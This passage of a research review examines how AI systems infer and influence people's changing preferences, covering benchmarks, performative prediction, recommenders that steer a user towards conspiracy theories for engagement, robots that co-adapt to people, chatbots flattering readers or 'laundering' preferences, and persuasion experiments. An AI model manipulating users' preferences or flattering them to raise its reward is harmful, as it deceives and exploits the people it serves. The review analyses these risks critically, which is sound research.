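| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The language model's accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 it reached with no information about the person. Without that information, it gave typical answers, which are close to most people's. The correlation is more revealing because it measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. The 500 answers improved the correlation, but at 0.197 it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

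Earlier studies reported much better results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites digital twins that matched people's answers 86 and 88 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. This adjustment for people's inconsistency is sensible, since no model can predict an answer that a person gives at random. But the ratios also count matches that a generic answer would have produced, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the language models' training data included some of the well-known survey questions used in those tests.

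The twins ran on GPT-4.1, according to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), so they probably fall short of what current models can do. But similar problems appear in more recent work on opinion polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

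Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers tended to be distorted towards stereotypes of people of the same age, income or political party. They did not study changes over time, but a model that predicts a person's answers from her demographic group may also rely on stereotypes of what new chief executives or new parents want when it predicts how she will change.

### Whether simulated users change too neatly

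HorizonBench rewards inferring a user's new preference from an event. One language model specified which preference each event would lead to, and another has to predict that preference. Human annotators mostly agreed with the intended answers, which shows that people share the same expectations about such events, but not that real people's preferences change that way.

Other benchmarks script the changes even more tightly. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) gives each simulated user five prewritten changes over four months, each prompted by something the assistant did. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) lists the old and new values of each preference before any conversation begins, then plans events in the user's life so that the topic comes up at least three more times, though a real person might never mention it again. In *PreCoMem* (2026), the instructions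 for writing the dialogue require the user to settle steadily into the new preference, whereas real people hesitate and relapse.

The models' failures on these tests are still worrying, because neat changes should be easier to follow than messy ones. But the tests may exaggerate how often the failure matters. In Li and colleagues' survey of real people, large changes followed 17.5 per cent of events and affected an average of 2.6 of the six related ratings. That is about 8 per cent of the ratings linked to an event (0.175 × 2.6 / 6), and some of those changes were probably noise. An assistant that heard about a real user's promotion and assumed her preferences were the same would usually be right. In HorizonBench, 59 per cent of the questions concern a changed preference, so the same assistant would appear to have failed to learn.

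A benchmark based on real behaviour could avoid this problem. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) build *PersonaMem-v3* from over a million records of what people liked, shared or skipped on social media over 30 days. They look for preferences that strengthen, fade or reverse, and treat isolated contradictions as noise. However, to protect privacy, the underlying dataset draws each "user" from a pool of about ten people with similar interests, which removes the individual histories needed to study change. If one person in the pool loses interest in football just as another discovers cooking, the records could appear to show a single person moving from football to cooking.

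HorizonBench's survey has the opposite limitation, since it follows real individuals but contains none of their conversations with an assistant. A study could combine the two by asking volunteers to share their conversations and rate the same preferences every few weeks. Researchers could then compare a model's predictions with a forecast that nothing has changed, which might be hard to beat because it would be right most of the time.

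## When the system's own actions change the person's preferences

Having a baby, fasting or getting a promotion can change what a person wants. So can a system that infers her preferences, such as a recommender or an assistant, because it acts on its estimate and its actions influence her. The system then gets its new data from the person it has influenced. Even if the estimate was wrong at first, her later behaviour may come to match it.

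### Predictions that make themselves true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give the example of a video platform that prominently displays the videos its model predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch them. Other predictions make themselves less accurate, as when a forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers to it.

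In an invented example, a music app predicts what share of a listener's songs will be jazz and puts the same share of jazz in its suggestions. She would play 20 per cent jazz if the app suggested none, and that share rises by 6 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of jazz in the suggestions. The app starts by predicting 20 per cent, and its developers retrain it every month on her latest choices.

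| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz the app predicts and suggests | 20% | 32% | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| Jazz she plays | 32% | 39% | 44% | 46% | 50% |

At 50 per cent the prediction is exactly right, and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, meaning the model is the best fit to the data its own use produces. They prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

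The app's records now look like those of a listener who has always wanted half her music to be jazz. More data of the same kind won't show whether the suggestions raised her share of jazz, because they have stopped varying. If the app suggested no jazz in a few randomly chosen weeks, a share raised by the suggestions would drop to 20 per cent, while the share of a listener who had always wanted half jazz would stay at 50.

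Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a system can therefore predict well in two ways. It can learn what people do now, or it can steer them towards behaviour that suits its predictions. They split a new model's error after deployment into two parts:

Risk(m, D(m)) = Risk(m, D(now)) + [Risk(m, D(m)) − Risk(m, D(now))]

Here m is the new model, D(now) is the data people produce now, and D(m) is the data they will produce once it is in use. Learning reduces the first part and steering reduces the second. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they induce. An app that got every listener to play one song on repeat would achieve that aim perfectly, so accurate predictions don't show that a system has served people well.

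### The dynamic reward MDP

To analyse such influence, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to a dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP). It has states s and actions a, as before, but also a set of possible reward functions R_θ. The label θ stands for everything about the person that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. The transition rule covers both the world and the person:

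P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In the switching filter, the chance that a person adopts a new goal depended only on their current goal. Here it can also depend on what the system does.

In their main example, a recommender can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist whenever it shows them, and he returns to his original outlook or keeps it whenever it does nothing.

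| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Reward by his altered preferences | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. The first exposure scores −100, because he still has his original preferences, and each later one scores +100. Over H steps, constant exposure earns 100H − 200 and doing nothing earns 10H. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but constant exposure earns more over three (100 versus 30) and over ten (800 versus 100). Under Bob's original preferences, those ten exposures would score −1,000.

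The recommender can end up changing Bob without anyone instructing it to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize total engagement are roughly maximizing reward as judged by the user's preferences at each moment, since each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and the system can cause a change from one to the other but can't reverse it. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon.

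Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait earns more immediate reward but makes users lose trust in the recommendations, so a system that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Another option is to score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts with his original outlook, the system leaves him alone. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he happens to lose interest, it draws him back in. This preference lock-in may persist even if the system asks Bob again later, because by then he would confirm that he likes what he sees.

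Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and then he hates it. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should keep encouraging him forever.

### Whose evaluation counts

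Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because never showing him conspiracy theories is best under his original preferences, while always showing them is best under his altered ones. Most people would side with his original preferences.

The paper then gives a different example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energized, she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. In this case, many people would side with the altered preferences, although some would find the nudging paternalistic. The two problems have the same states, actions, rewards and transitions, so any rule that relies on these alone must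 treat Bob and Diana alike. The cases differ in how the preferences changed, which is also the difference between legitimate and arbitrary change.

As with Alice and her fast food, the designer still has to decide whose evaluation counts after adding θ to the state. At the first exposure, Bob has his original preferences before the step and his altered ones after it, and either set could be used to score the step. Using the preferences he has before each step gives real-time reward, which creates an incentive to influence him. The enlarged state is equally compatible with any other choice. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective, an ordinary MDP can represent it, if necessary by recording the whole history in the state.

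### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system that can influence preferences.

| Objective | What it maximizes | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, scored by the preferences held at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | All steps, scored by the preferences held at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
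| Initial reward | All steps, scored by the preferences held at the start | Lock-in, and cases like Derek's |
| Natural-shift reward | Each step, scored by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving those preferences, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided preferences evolve as they would have without the system | Often leaves nothing to do |
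| Myopic reward | The next step only | Still permits clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | All steps, scored by one reward function chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | An outcome at least as good as inaction by every reward function, with no further gain possible for one that costs another nothing | Inaction is often the only option |

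Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer can get a high rating by flattering or misleading the reader. In Bob's case, even a single step gives the system an incentive to influence him, because the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who then scores it at +100.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, goes to the other extreme. By Bob's original preferences, every exposure is 110 worse than doing nothing, so any plan that includes one fails the test. The system could still help with something both versions of Bob want, such as his tax return, but it does nothing when a person's possible selves disagree about everything it can do.

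These objectives fail in toy problems where the system knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change them, so better inference can't solve the problem by itself. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive objective exists, but note that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and propose limiting it. Their system would maximize an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several constraints. One limits how much conflict the system may cause between her momentary wants, goals, identity and values. Another limits how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back with the preferences she ends up with.

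Bob would pass the second test even if he became a contented conspiracy theorist, so the test has the same weakness as final reward. Kanwal and Tran also want to restrict how much a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, and most of Bob's protection would have to come from that restriction. Someone must still decide how large a shift to allow. Their framework is a sketch, and they have not tested it.

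### Estimating what a recommender would do to its users

A limit on preference shifts is useful only if someone can measure them, preferably before a system goes live. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the logs of earlier recommenders to learn how preferences change. The logs record which items each user saw and which one she chose. The model represents her preferences as a hidden list of numbers u and an item's features as a list x, so the item's value to her is u · x. It assumes that she chooses by the Boltzmann rule.

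A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences. The choice rule uses this distribution to predict what she will choose from the next set of items, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the logged choices. Because the network can predict choices only through preferences, it has to learn how preferences depend on what people saw before.

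To assess a new recommender, the researchers have it pick a set of items, then use the network to simulate the user's choice. They add the set and the choice to her history and repeat. This forecasts how her preferences would develop under the recommender before anyone deploys it.

Ideally, the researchers would compare the forecast with a user who could see all the content and decide for herself what to make of it. As a substitute, they simulate a recommender that suggests items at random, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. They then score each recommender's items three times, by the user's preferences at the time, by her original preferences, and by those she would have had under random suggestions. A recommender that has changed its users' preferences a great deal will score well on the first measure and badly on the other two. The researchers train the penalized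 version on the sum of all three scores.

The tests used simulated users whose tastes drift towards those they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, so a recommender gains engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

| Recommender | Score by present preferences | By original preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
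| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans for the long term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes to a single region, where they chose items they would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which would give a company paid by the click a reason not to adopt it.

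The researchers calculated these scores from the true rules that governed the simulated users. When they estimated the scores with the learned network, the unpenalized long-term recommender scored 8.91 instead of 6.33, and the penalized one scored 14.87 instead of 16.05. The estimates ranked the two correctly but made the harmful recommender look better than it was, and with real users there would be no true scores to check them against.

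Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real preferences may change in more complicated ways. The random recommender is also an odd substitute for having no recommender, because people without one search for things and ask their friends. A randomized experiment can provide a better baseline. Kanwal and Tran cite a study that removed some people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US elections. These people followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being.

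### Robots and people who adapt to each other

Robotics researchers face the same loop on a smaller scale, because people who work with a robot adjust to it. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, assume that a person has a hidden strategy z in each round of a task and revises it between rounds:

z_{i+1} = f(z_i, τ_i)

Here τ_i is what the robot did and experienced in round i, and f is the person's way of responding. One person copies the robot's last choice, another avoids it, and a third ignores the robot. The function f can also change without warning. The robot observes only its own states, actions and rewards. From these, the RILI method learns to predict the person's next strategy and how the person revises it. The robot then chooses actions that maximize reward over many rounds. Nobody programs it to influence people, but it learns to do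 so when that raises its reward.

In one study, 22 people played tag against a virtual robot, trying to avoid capture by choosing where to hide on a circle. Over 15,000 rounds, the robot caught them 37 per cent more often using RILI than using LILI, an earlier method that assumes everyone responds alike. The robot started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it could reach people there more easily. By the last 1,000 rounds, people were hiding there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI.

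In another study, 11 people chose coloured blocks while a robot arm tried to pick the same ones. LILI reached for the middle block 87 per cent of the time, although people chose it in only 34 per cent of rounds. Two participants liked to copy the robot's previous choice, so they came to pick the middle block as well, which made LILI's prediction right. Parekh and Losey found that LILI did better with these two than with anyone else.

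Both studies show influence on what people do from one round to the next, but not on what they ultimately want. The players in the game of tag still wanted to escape.

*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model whose state includes both the physical task and the person's internal state, such as trust, comfort and expectations. The transition rule describes how the robot's actions affect both. The robot maintains a belief about the person's internal state and has two rewards, one for progress on the task and one for the person's satisfaction, so it might work more slowly for a while to regain someone's trust.

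The satisfaction reward has the same weakness as real-time reward. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that a robot might sometimes aim to create a pleasant surprise by exceeding low expectations. A robot rewarded for this also has an incentive to keep expectations low.

The only assumption tested so far is that a robot's behaviour affects how people perceive it. Students steered a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently, as instructed, and observers who didn't know the instructions rated its competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This is good evidence that people notice incompetent steering, but it provides little evidence about whether a robot can change their values.

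### The same model can help or steer

A system that can change someone's state of mind for the better can use the same means to change it for the worse. Tsoi and colleagues call this problem influential inseparability. For example, a personal trainer must predict how Diana will feel after a nudge in order to help her without pestering her, and a recommender needs the same kind of prediction about Bob's reaction to a video to draw him into conspiracy theories.

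Carroll and colleagues used the same learned model of how users change to train two long-term recommenders, which differed only in whether the objective included the penalty. Judged by the true rules, the recommender with the penalty scored 15.52, nearly as high as the penalized recommender trained on the true rules. The one without it scored 3.36, the lowest score in the tests, below even the unpenalized recommender trained on the true rules.

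*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) extends the concern to chatbots. A model that has learned which arguments and emotional appeals work on a user could gradually shift her preferences towards whatever is commercially or politically useful. The paper calls this preference laundering, because the system would appear to serve her wishes while pursuing its own objectives.

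The danger remains even if the model leaves out preference change. A recommender trained by trial and error can learn to show Bob content that changes his preferences because doing so increases its reward, even if it doesn't represent those preferences. Its developers would then have no way to detect the change. Tsoi and colleagues suggest limiting how fast a robot may change someone's trust, which its designers can do only if they model trust.

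Developers could also give the model of preference change to auditors and keep it out of the system that chooses actions. This would make deliberate steering harder, but the system could still learn from its rewards alone to influence people.

### How much influence experiments have found

An incentive to influence people matters only if the system can influence them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that found no effect on behaviour. About 150 of the 572 participants served as human advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with a human adviser and some with nobody.

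| Advice | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| From a person | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although people rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice. The study could have missed a moderate effect. Its test statistic is consistent with AI advice lowering donations by up to about £10 or raising them by up to about £1, compared with no advice.

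The AI seems to have adapted its advice to users' views, which may explain why it had little influence on them. When the researchers asked the model by itself how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed the user's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers.

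The researchers had instructed the model to advise, not to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told an AI to persuade, and the results were very different. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The two experiments also used different charities, models and sums of money, so the instruction to persuade may not explain the whole difference.

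About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another chance to donate and detected no effect of the earlier conversation. In their studies of political attitudes, AI shifted people's agreement with a policy by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation, but by only 1.9 points five to ten months later. Most of this influence would look like a passing mood to a system predicting what someone wants.

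Persuasion may also change a person's beliefs without changing her preferences. The AI's advantage over human persuaders came largely from the number of factual claims it made, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. If a false claim persuaded her, correcting it could undo the change, but a DR-MDP would still count that change as an ordinary change in θ.

Most participants in the attitude studies talked to the AI for about 15 minutes, whereas a recommender or a personal assistant can influence someone every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. These experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people stop responding after the first few. If the 1.9 points remaining after each conversation did add up, ten conversations would move someone by 19 points.
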